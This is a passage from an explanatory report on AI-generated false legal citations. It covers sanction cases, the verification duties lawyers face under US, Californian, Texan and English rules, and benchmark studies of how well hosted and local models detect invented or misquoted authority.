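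False citations have continued to appear in the United Kingdom. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reports 76 confirmed or suspected cases as of September 2026. In one of these, from November 2025, an immigration tribunal referred a lawyer to the regulator over one invented case and four misrepresented ones. That same month, a commercial court in Qatar went further than the English judges had by holding a lawyer in contempt over two invented cases, though it required only an apology and the publication of its judgment.

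### What the record cannot show

Nobody counts the court filings in which lawyers used AI without a mistake, so none of these figures gives an error rate. The 361 cases from 2026 involving American lawyers would be about 0.4% of AI-assisted filings if there were 100,000 such filings, and less than 0.01% if there were five million. The figures also don't show which tools are more reliable. ChatGPT appears in four times as many lawyers' cases as Claude, which appears in 14, but that could reflect how many lawyers use each.

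The list also misses errors that never reached a written decision. Opposing lawyers may resolve an error by email, and a judge may ignore a bad citation that doesn't affect the outcome. Misrepresented cases are especially likely to escape notice. Charlotin does not try to cover all false citations, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because its court records are not accessible.

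## What must a lawyer check before relying on a model's output?

Before filing a brief, an American lawyer should confirm that every authority in it exists, is still good law and supports the point it is cited for. For work that will not go to a court, such as a summary of contracts, the lawyer can sometimes check less if they have good reason to trust the tool. The duty to check is the same whether the model runs in the lawyer's office or on a provider's machines.

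### Where the duty comes from

In federal civil cases, the duty to check comes mainly from Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. The certification is to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's citation without checking it has made no inquiry, even if they sincerely believe the citation is correct.

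Rule 11 is decades older than language models, and JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* reports that the federal court there reminded litigants that the rule applies however they prepare a filing. How much checking is reasonable depends partly on the time available, but looking up a case takes minutes, so a deadline is a poor excuse for not doing it.

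The ABA's model rules add four duties, most of which also apply outside court:

| Model rule | What it requires | What that means for someone who used a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | The knowledge, skill and thoroughness that the work reasonably needs | Know that models invent and misread authority, and check for it |
| 3.3, candour | No knowingly false statements of law to a court, correction of material ones already made, and disclosure of directly adverse controlling authority | Correct a false citation on learning of it, and look for cases the model left out |
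| 5.1, supervising lawyers | Reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules | Write a policy on AI and enforce it |
| 5.3, help from nonlawyers | Reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct fits the lawyer's own duties | Instruct and supervise the paralegal who uses the model |

An honest mistake can become a breach of candour if the lawyer leaves it uncorrected. In *Rochon Eidsvig Rochon Hafer v. JGB Collateral* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2025), a lawyer cited four cases that neither her opponent nor the court could find. The judges accepted that she had not meant to deceive, but she had neither explained nor corrected the citations after her opponent pointed them out. The court found that she had violated her duties of competence and candour.

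Using a model makes it harder for a lawyer to meet the duty to disclose adverse authority. Hosted models often fail legal research questions by leaving something out, and a lawyer cannot find a missing case by checking the citations in a draft.

### How much checking the ABA expects

Formal Opinion 512, from the ABA's ethics committee, says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts could first test the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the other contracts. The opinion adds that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has used it before and has grounds to rely on it.

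The committee's reasoning favours tested tools over untested ones, although its wording seems to favour Westlaw and Lexis over a general model on a firm's own server. The phrase "designed for legal practice" describes a product's purpose, not its error rate. Months before the committee published its opinion, Magesh and colleagues had found frequent hallucinations in tools of this kind. A firm that has tested a local model on its own leases has more reason to trust it with leases than a firm has to trust a legal product it bought last week and has not tested.

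The committee gave lawyers much less discretion in litigation. Before submitting anything to a court, they must review the model's output, including the citations, correct misstatements of law and misleading arguments, and add any controlling authority that is missing.

### What a firm's own test can justify

A small test can justify less trust than it seems to. Suppose a lawyer compares 50 contracts with a local model's summaries and finds no errors. If the model got 6% of summaries wrong, the lawyer would have about a 5% chance of finding none in that sample, so the test cannot comfortably rule out 60 bad summaries in a batch of 1,000. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 contracts without an error.

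A test result also applies only to documents like those tested and to the same set-up. A test on two-page confidentiality agreements is weak evidence of how a model will handle 80-page loan agreements. The set-up is easier to keep the same with a local model, because its weights don't change until the firm changes them, while a provider may replace a hosted model with one that performs differently. The firm still has to repeat the test if it compresses the model, rewrites the prompt or changes the search software.

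Good results on any realistic test would not excuse a lawyer from checking the citations in a brief, because even with a low error rate, there is a real chance that a long brief contains a false one.

### California's new statute

California's Senate Bill 574 requires lawyers who use generative AI to take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and correct errors, and bars them from delegating the practice of law to it (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). The "reasonable steps" wording is compatible with the ABA committee's approach, in which a lawyer can check a well-tested tool less.

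The act leaves no such room for citations. It also amends California's counterpart to Rule 11, so that no paper filed in court may contain a citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting it "has not personally verified". The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted by Carolino, points out that this covers every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal, a research service or an old brief. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, who left the citations to a junior colleague and a paralegal, would probably have broken this rule. ComplexDiscovery considers the rule the part of the bill most likely to come up in a sanctions motion.

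The statute does not define "verified". An earlier version required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that the legislature removed "read and". A lawyer might now argue that finding the case in a database is enough. Holland & Knight takes a stricter view, that reasonable verification may mean confirming that the authority exists, remains good law and supports the proposition. A lawyer cannot confirm that an authority supports the proposition without reading at least part of the opinion, so the deletion may matter less than it seems.

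Under this section of California law, a lawyer can avoid a sanction by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days of receiving a sanctions motion or the judge's own order to explain. Federal Rule 11 allows this only when the other side moves for sanctions. California courts can also use other powers to punish false citations. If a court imposes a sanction under this section, the firm normally shares responsibility with the lawyer.

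### The State Bar's proposals

The State Bar of California is separately considering changes to its professional conduct rules, at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Its first draft went further than the ABA. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reported in May that the draft would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. Read literally, this meant a lawyer would have had to verify all 1,000 contract summaries, however well the tool had done in testing.

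The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the bar's ethics committee softened in June, would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about what they put into a tool and what comes out. The explicit duty to verify would cover authorities cited to a court, a client or another party, so an advice letter with a false citation would breach the standard even if no judge saw it. Before a court, the lawyer would also have to ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

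Public comment on the revised version closed on 6 August 2026, and *Commit or Abstain?* still described the candour change as a proposal in October. The changes are all to the comments explaining the rules. Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the changes create no new duties and only spell out what most states' rules already imply. That seems right for citations, where courts had been sanctioning lawyers for three years without such a comment.

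A lawyer may need to check more than whether the output is accurate. Morris (2026) worries in *Supplemental Public Comment* that a lawyer might adopt a reasonable-looking answer without understanding the assumptions behind it. He wants an identifiable lawyer to make the important legal judgments, and he wants important statements of fact and law to be traceable to reliable sources. But he opposes a general rule that lawyers must keep every prompt.

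### Texas

The Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rewritten Rule 13 on 26 June 2026 (Supreme Court of Texas, *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13*, 2026). Under the rewritten rule, anyone who signs a filing represents that they have "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy", including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A parallel rule for appeals also covers references to the trial record.

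The wording is stricter than Rule 11, under which signers vouch only that, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry, a filing is not groundless. The statement about accuracy has no such qualification, so a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a false quotation could be in breach. However, the judge would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate.

The court's comment excludes disputes about how to interpret or apply a real authority. For example, if a hypothetical case, *Harlow v. Pike*, required employers to give written notice before searching a worker's locker, a lawyer could safely argue that the rule extends to desk drawers. Citing *Harlow* for the claim that employers don't need to give notice would probably count as a fabricated holding.

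The Texas rule also covers people without lawyers, who account for more of the American cases in Charlotin's list than lawyers do. California's ban on unverified citations refers only to attorneys.

The Supreme Court of Texas expected its rule changes to take effect on 1 October 2026, once it had considered public comments. In early September, the court's *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, and in October *Commit or Abstain?* described the rule as a proposal. A lawyer filing in Texas should look up the current text.

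### Rules for the courts themselves

California regulates its courts' use of AI separately. Rule of Court 10.430, which the Judicial Council of California (2025) considered that July, took effect on 1 September. Each court had until 15 December to adopt a policy on generative AI or forbid its use (Open Legal Blog Archive, *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*, 2025). A policy must cover privacy, bias, accuracy and disclosure. Each court decides the details, so clerks in one county may be allowed to use a tool that is forbidden in another.

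A companion guideline, Standard 10.80, lets judges use AI in deciding cases. California now treats private arbitrators more strictly than judges, because SB 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The act also requires the Judicial Council to revisit the standard for judges.

### Disclosure or verification

Some courts have asked lawyers to disclose that they used AI. The Texas Lawbook describes two early examples from 2023. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required litigants to file a certificate about generative AI. The federal appeals court for the region then proposed a certificate stating either that the lawyer had used no generative AI or that a human had checked all the generated text. It dropped the proposal in 2024.

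Disclosure shows a judge which briefs might need closer attention, but it doesn't make their citations correct. It also depends on lawyers knowing what they used, and the supervising lawyer in *Cassata* had only a vague idea of his firm's AI tools. A lawyer can meet a duty to verify citations without knowing where they came from.

Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who submits AI-generated material to review it for errors. The rules also require disclosure in *ex parte* submissions, which a judge may consider without hearing from the other side. Disclosure makes sense there because no opponent is present to catch a mistake.

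SB 574 goes much further, requiring California lawyers from January to disclose the use of generative AI "for all documents submitted to the court". The act sets no minimum level of AI use, so the duty could apply to a lawyer who asked a model to shorten one paragraph. If most briefs soon carry the same notice, judges will learn little from it.

Under the English judiciary's guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly need not normally mention it, though a judge may ask them to confirm that they have checked their citations. In *Ayinde*, the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or a reputable publisher's database. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work they rely on. In its October 2025 guide, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe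 also treats checking the output as part of a lawyer's competence.

### What changes when the model is local

Lawyers have the same duties to verify a model's output when they run the model locally. SB 574 defines generative AI by what it produces, so using a model on a laptop carries the same duties to check and disclose as using ChatGPT. Rule 11 and the Texas proposal apply to filings, whatever software the lawyer used.

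Compliance with the confidentiality rules does depend on how the model is set up. SB 574 lets a lawyer enter confidential information only if access to that information is limited to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorised, who must have a duty to protect it. A local server with proper permissions easily meets that test. A hosted service could also meet it if the contract binds the provider's staff. A local system might not meet it if everyone in the building can read everyone else's chats.

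A small local model will often need more checking than a good hosted one. A machine with no network connection cannot look anything up, so the lawyer has to check the model's citations on another computer. Running the model locally can still protect confidentiality, since looking up a published case in a database reveals far less than uploading the client's file.

### Checking one citation

Suppose a model's draft contains this sentence: "An employer must give 'written notice before any search.' *Harlow v. Pike*, 41 Ex. Rep. 200, 207." A full check would go as follows.

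1. **Look up the reference, not just the name.** Enter "41 Ex. Rep. 200" in a legal database and confirm that it leads to *Harlow v. Pike*, and that the court and date match the brief. Asking the model whether the case is real is not a check.
2. **Compare the quotation.** Turn to page 207 and read the words against the brief, including any that the brief has left out.
3. **Find out who is speaking.** The sentence could come from a dissent, or from the court's summary of an argument that it went on to reject.
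4. **Read enough to know what the court decided.** If *Harlow* concerned only government employees, it may not help a client who works for a shop.
5. **Check that it is still good law.** A citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, lists later decisions that reversed, overruled or criticised the case. For a statute, confirm which version was in force on the date that matters.
6. **Check its weight.** A decision from another state may be persuasive, but it does not bind the judge.
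7. **Search for authority on the other side.** The model may have left out a later case that limits *Harlow*.
8. **Repeat the comparison after the last edit.** A model asked to shorten a brief can change a quotation that was correct an hour earlier.

The first step takes a minute or two. The middle steps, which would have exposed the errors in *Farris*, take most of the time. A sole practitioner who cancels a Westlaw subscription to pay for a local model will still need access to a citator.

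### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in speed from using a model brings a matching need to check its output by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that models have no dependable connection to the truth and do not show how they reached an answer, while lawyers have strict duties not to mislead the court. The paper does not measure lawyers' time.

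The best reply is that careful lawyers always read the cases they cited. Take a brief with 20 authorities and some invented but plausible figures:

| Task | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cases | 6 hours | Minutes |
| Reading them, at 15 minutes each | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Writing or revising | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 16 hours | About 9 hours |

The model saves about seven hours even though the lawyer reads every case, but errors reduce the saving. If each bad citation takes half an hour to replace, four take two hours and 14 cancel the saving. A good hosted model with search should produce far fewer than 14, but a small local model citing American cases from memory might not.

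Yuvaraj's argument is stronger for a specialist who already knows the leading cases. That lawyer would have spent little time searching without the model, so every unfamiliar case in the draft is extra reading. The argument is weaker for translating a letter or summarising a statement, where there are no citations to look up.

Some experimental evidence counts against the paradox. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without AI, and those with AI were considerably more productive on most of them. But the students did not face sanctions, so they may have checked less than a lawyer should.

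How much checking an output needs depends on how serious an error would be. *Commit or Abstain?* scores systems by counting each wrong citation as 1, 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary review by a person. It tries all three weights because no empirical estimate exists for legal research.

By a rough calculation, fines alone don't give lawyers enough reason to read every case a fairly accurate tool cites. At $300 an hour, 15 minutes with a case costs $75. If one citation in 100 is wrong, a lawyer spends $7,500 to find it, while the median payment among the sanctioned American lawyers who had to pay was $3,000. A one-minute lookup to confirm that a case exists costs $5, or $500 per error found, so a lawyer who considered only fines would do the lookups and skip the reading. This calculation leaves out the harm to the client, who may lose the case over a misread holding, and to the opponent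 and the judge, who have to spend their own time finding the error. The temptation to skip the reading will grow as the tools improve.

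## Can a citation check be run in-house, and how well does it work?

A firm can use free data and ordinary software to confirm in-house that most published American cases exist and to check quotations against the opinions. Checking whether a case supports a lawyer's point takes a person or a language model. The open-weight models researchers have tested for this either miss many errors or flag many sound citations. None of the tests discussed here covers a complete citation checker that runs entirely offline.

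### Three checks of rising difficulty

1. **Does the authority exist?** This needs an index that matches case names to volume and page numbers.
2. **Is the quotation exact?** This needs the text of the opinion, with its page numbers.
3. **Does the authority support the point?** This needs the same text and a reader who understands both the opinion and the brief.

Westlaw and Lexis, the most complete American legal databases, are commercial and online, so a citation checker without an internet connection cannot use them. For many cases, they are the only databases that have the official page numbers.

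### What a firm can download

CourtListener is the best free source of case law. According to Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources*, CourtListener has more than nine million decisions from over 2,000 courts, including more than 99% of the precedential case law published in the United States. Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data* offers the opinions for download, along with a table of which opinions cite which. The files have no known copyright restrictions.

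Free Law Project produces a complete new set of files at the end of each quarter. A firm using the September files in mid-December would therefore not find a genuine decision from October. The firm has to replace its copy every quarter and look up the newest cases some other way.

The other large source is Harvard's law library, which has a collection of 6.7 million cases scanned from 40 million pages, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*. LawNext's *The Inside Story of the Caselaw Access Project* (2024) reports that an agreement with the company that paid for the scanning restricted commercial use until 1 March 2024, but law firms may now use the cases freely. Practice Source notes that the collection stops at 2020. CourtListener already draws on it, so most firms would do better to start there.

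Even CourtListener has larger gaps than the 99% figure suggests. Its lookup service could not find 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 different citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs. Most of these 2,854 used the numbers that Westlaw and Lexis assign to decisions. Both figures can be right because the 99% covers only precedential decisions, and CourtListener may hold a decision without listing its Westlaw number.

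An in-house checker should report a citation it cannot find as "not in our copy" rather than as fake. In Ovcharov's Ukrainian test, an incomplete database made real citations look invented.

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes CourtListener's online service, which gives one result when it recognises the reporter but finds no case at that page, and another when it doesn't recognise the reporter at all, as with "33 Umbrella 422". The second result is much stronger evidence of an invented citation. The service recognises citations with a program called Eyecite, which a firm can run on its own machines. The service does not look up statutes, so a firm needs a separate source for those.

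Matching case names causes more false alarms. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reports that when LawSites tried a commercial checker, it marked real cases invalid because of differences in citation style. One citation had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice". The reviewer preferred these false alarms to missed errors, but a firm can avoid many false alarms by expanding standard abbreviations before comparing names.

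The free data also lacks a citator. The table of citing cases lists later decisions for a lawyer to read, but it doesn't show which, if any, overruled the case.

### What an online lookup reveals

A firm can fill gaps in its own copy by looking up cases online. If it sends CourtListener only a volume, reporter and page number, it reveals an interest in one published decision. CourtListener also accepts up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages, and finds the citations in it, but a lawyer who uses that option sends the draft brief to an outsider. The firm can avoid this by extracting the citations in-house with Eyecite and sending only those, although 20 lookups in a row could still suggest what the brief is about.

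A model that writes its own searches can reveal more. Liu and colleagues print some of the searches that GPT-5 ran while checking old briefs. One search combined the name of a Supreme Court case with the phrases "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs". That brief was already public, but the same search run before filing would have shown the search company which argument the lawyers were preparing.

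The open-weight models in that study ran on the researchers' own graphics cards, but they too sent searches to CourtListener and the web.

### Matching quotations

Ordinary software can compare a quotation with the opinion word by word without a language model, though it has to ignore line breaks and allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. This comparison also catches human mistakes. In a brief written before ChatGPT existed, Liu and colleagues found the quotation "so theoretical and broad" where the opinion has "so abstract and sweeping".

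Page numbers are harder to check. About 20% of the opinions the models retrieved in that study had no usable text or no page numbering. The software can often confirm that the words are in the opinion but not that they are on the cited page.

Language models often miss citations to the wrong page of the right case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 configurations of hosted models a passage from a legal document and the text of the page it cited. Some of the citations were correct, and Verma had altered the others. The models caught 93% to 100% of the altered citations that led to an unrelated case. When the altered citation led to a different page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs.

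In one example, a passage quoted a decision about a Trump casino for the rule that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and supported it with a sentence that isn't on that page.

In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed an altered citation with a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. A simple text search would have caught those errors, so a firm should run one before using a model to check citations.

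Verma also tried instructing the models to check the cited page more strictly, which made them reject more citations, both wrong and correct. On court opinions, GPT-4.1 caught 66.2% of the wrong pages, up from 38.4%, but it also rejected 22.7% of the correct citations, up from 11.2%.

### Does the case support the point?

Models do better when they have the whole opinion and the question is whether it supports a claim anywhere. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test of 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The opinion supports some claims, contradicts others and does not mention the rest. These are the results for the open-weight models:

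| Model | Correct | Contradicted claims accepted | Unmentioned claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

The best hosted model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it was also used in building the test. The open-weight models came close, but the top three are too large for most firms' hardware. Llama 3.3, one of the models the Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs, accepted almost half of the claims that do not appear in the opinion.

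Every model was worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. Some errors occurred because the models used legal knowledge from outside the opinion. For example, one claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the section number of the offence, so the claim counts as unsupported in the test, but most models marked it as supported. Many lawyers would accept the claim too, so some of these errors may be harmless.

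An AI model wrote the claims, and they concern only one court. Each claim is a single sentence already paired with the right opinion, whereas a checker used in practice has to find the opinion first.

### A test of the whole job

Liu and colleagues tested models on the whole citation check with the LePhantomCite data set. It contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of those citations have an error. The researchers took most of the excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors of the five kinds in their taxonomy. The other 300 are AI-written statements of a case's holding.

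The models had to list every faulty piece of text in 390 of the excerpts. In the search version, they could look up citations, search the web, and read opinions, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. Recall is the share of real errors flagged, and precision is the share of flags that were right. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

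GPT-5 with search had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Those two figures imply its precision:

0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.41

About six in ten of its flags were therefore false alarms. Each flag marks a piece of text, such as a case name or a quotation, so one citation can produce several flags.

| Model | Where it ran | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
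| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Researchers' machine | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Researchers' machine | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Researchers' machine | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 20.7% |

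Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used its own search software, so its lead over GPT-5 may not come from the model alone.

Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single graphics card, is the most promising of the local models. With search, it found every nonexistent case and 96.5% of the mismatched names, but only 64.3% of the misquotations and 48.9% of the misrepresented holdings, compared with 95.2% and 83.2% for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B, which suits a desktop graphics card, missed four in ten of the nonexistent cases, though a simple database lookup would catch them.

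The weaker models also tended to treat a case's absence from the database as proof that the citation was invented. The test included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not find. Qwen3.6-27B flagged 82 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 confirmed some of the others on the web, which an offline checker could not do.

Thorough checking is slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

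### False alarms when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, presumably far more than in most briefs, and a checker's precision falls as errors become rarer. Assuming for simplicity that each flag concerns a different citation, GPT-5 would find about 208 of the 246 wrong citations in a set of 1,000. At 41% precision, it would also flag about 301 of the 754 sound citations, or 40%.

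If only 10 of the 1,000 citations were wrong, GPT-5 would find about eight of them and wrongly flag nearly 400 others. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct at different error rates, assuming each system still flags the same shares of faulty and sound citations.

| System | 25% of citations wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76% | 34% | 9% |
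| GPT-5 | 41% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 29% | 6% | 1% |

In a brief with 20 sound citations, GPT-5 would raise about eight false alarms and Claude Code about one. The real numbers are probably lower, because the same citation can be flagged more than once. Still, a lawyer who sees eight false warnings in every brief will soon ignore them. A firm would do better to use such a checker to decide which cases to read first and most carefully, since a lawyer has to read all of them before filing anyway.

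### When the right case is missing

A checker also has to recognise when none of the available authorities fits. *Commit or Abstain?* tests this by adding a sixth choice, "none of these", to the five holdings in each CaseHOLD question. It also replaces the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions.

The six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those 1,670 questions.

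The study also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each choice instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the same questions. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the questions where the right holding was among the choices, compared with 4.2% for Gemini.

Combining two models worked better than using either alone. Under the agreement rule, the software accepts Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity picks the same one, and otherwise sends the question to a person. On 3,720 questions, this rule cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%, but raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. A review is needless if the right holding was among the choices.

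Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on *k*, the weight the study gives a wrong citation when a needless review counts as 1. Each method's penalty is *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews. The table gives the penalty per 100 questions, and its last row adds a firm that sends every question to a person who makes no mistakes.

| Method | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 | Cost at *k* = 10 |
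|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Agreement rule | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| Everything to a person | 0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

The agreement rule avoids 9.0 wrong citations but adds 9.7 reviews, so it breaks even at *k* = 9.7 ÷ 9.0, or about 1.1. If a review takes 15 minutes, the rule is worth using when a wrong citation is worse than losing about 16 minutes of work, which is true of almost any wrong citation in a court filing.

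This rule also has an upper limit, a *k* of about 6, above which sending every question to a person costs less. More cautious combinations suit those cases better. At *k* = 10, the best combination for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

Both models in this example were externally hosted. The study did not test the agreement rule with two local models, so a firm that cannot send its drafts outside would have to measure the benefit for itself.

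### Training a local checker

The study fine-tuned one local model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions, which took about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. One version learned from the probabilities that Jev gave to each choice, and another from the correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when a holding was right | Calibration error |
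|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |

Accuracy and wrong picks rose together because the untrained model answered "none" to most questions. That was often right when the holding was missing, but it made the model nearly useless when the holding was there. Training on the correct answers raised the number of correct responses by about 1,900 on the 3,644 questions that had a right holding and lowered it by about 270 on the 1,670 that didn't. A firm that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop.

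Training also made the model well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, was about 50 percentage points for the untrained model and two or three for the trained versions. With a calibrated model, a firm can send every answer below, say, 90% to a person, and adjust that threshold to the stakes. The higher rate of wrong picks therefore depends partly on where the firm sets the threshold.

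Asking an ordinary model to rate its confidence does not work as well. In a pilot for the same study, GPT-6 Luna rated its wrong picks at 91% confidence on average.

CaseHOLD includes correct answers, and training on them produced a more accurate model than training on another model's probabilities. Training on probabilities is more useful where nobody has labelled the answers. A firm can collect them by running the other model on published opinions, so no client material has to leave the firm, but the local model will reproduce the other model's mistakes.

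A firm could not use this model as it stands to check a brief, because it chooses from a list of holdings and never reads the cited opinion. The study covers only one task, in English and on American law, and each version was trained only once. The missing authority is also artificial. In practice, the right case may be missing because a later court overruled it, it comes from another state or it never existed, and the test includes none of these.

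The researchers also chose how often the right holding would be missing. About two-thirds of Gemini's wrong citations came from questions where it was missing, so the break-even point could be quite different in a firm whose database nearly always contains the right case.
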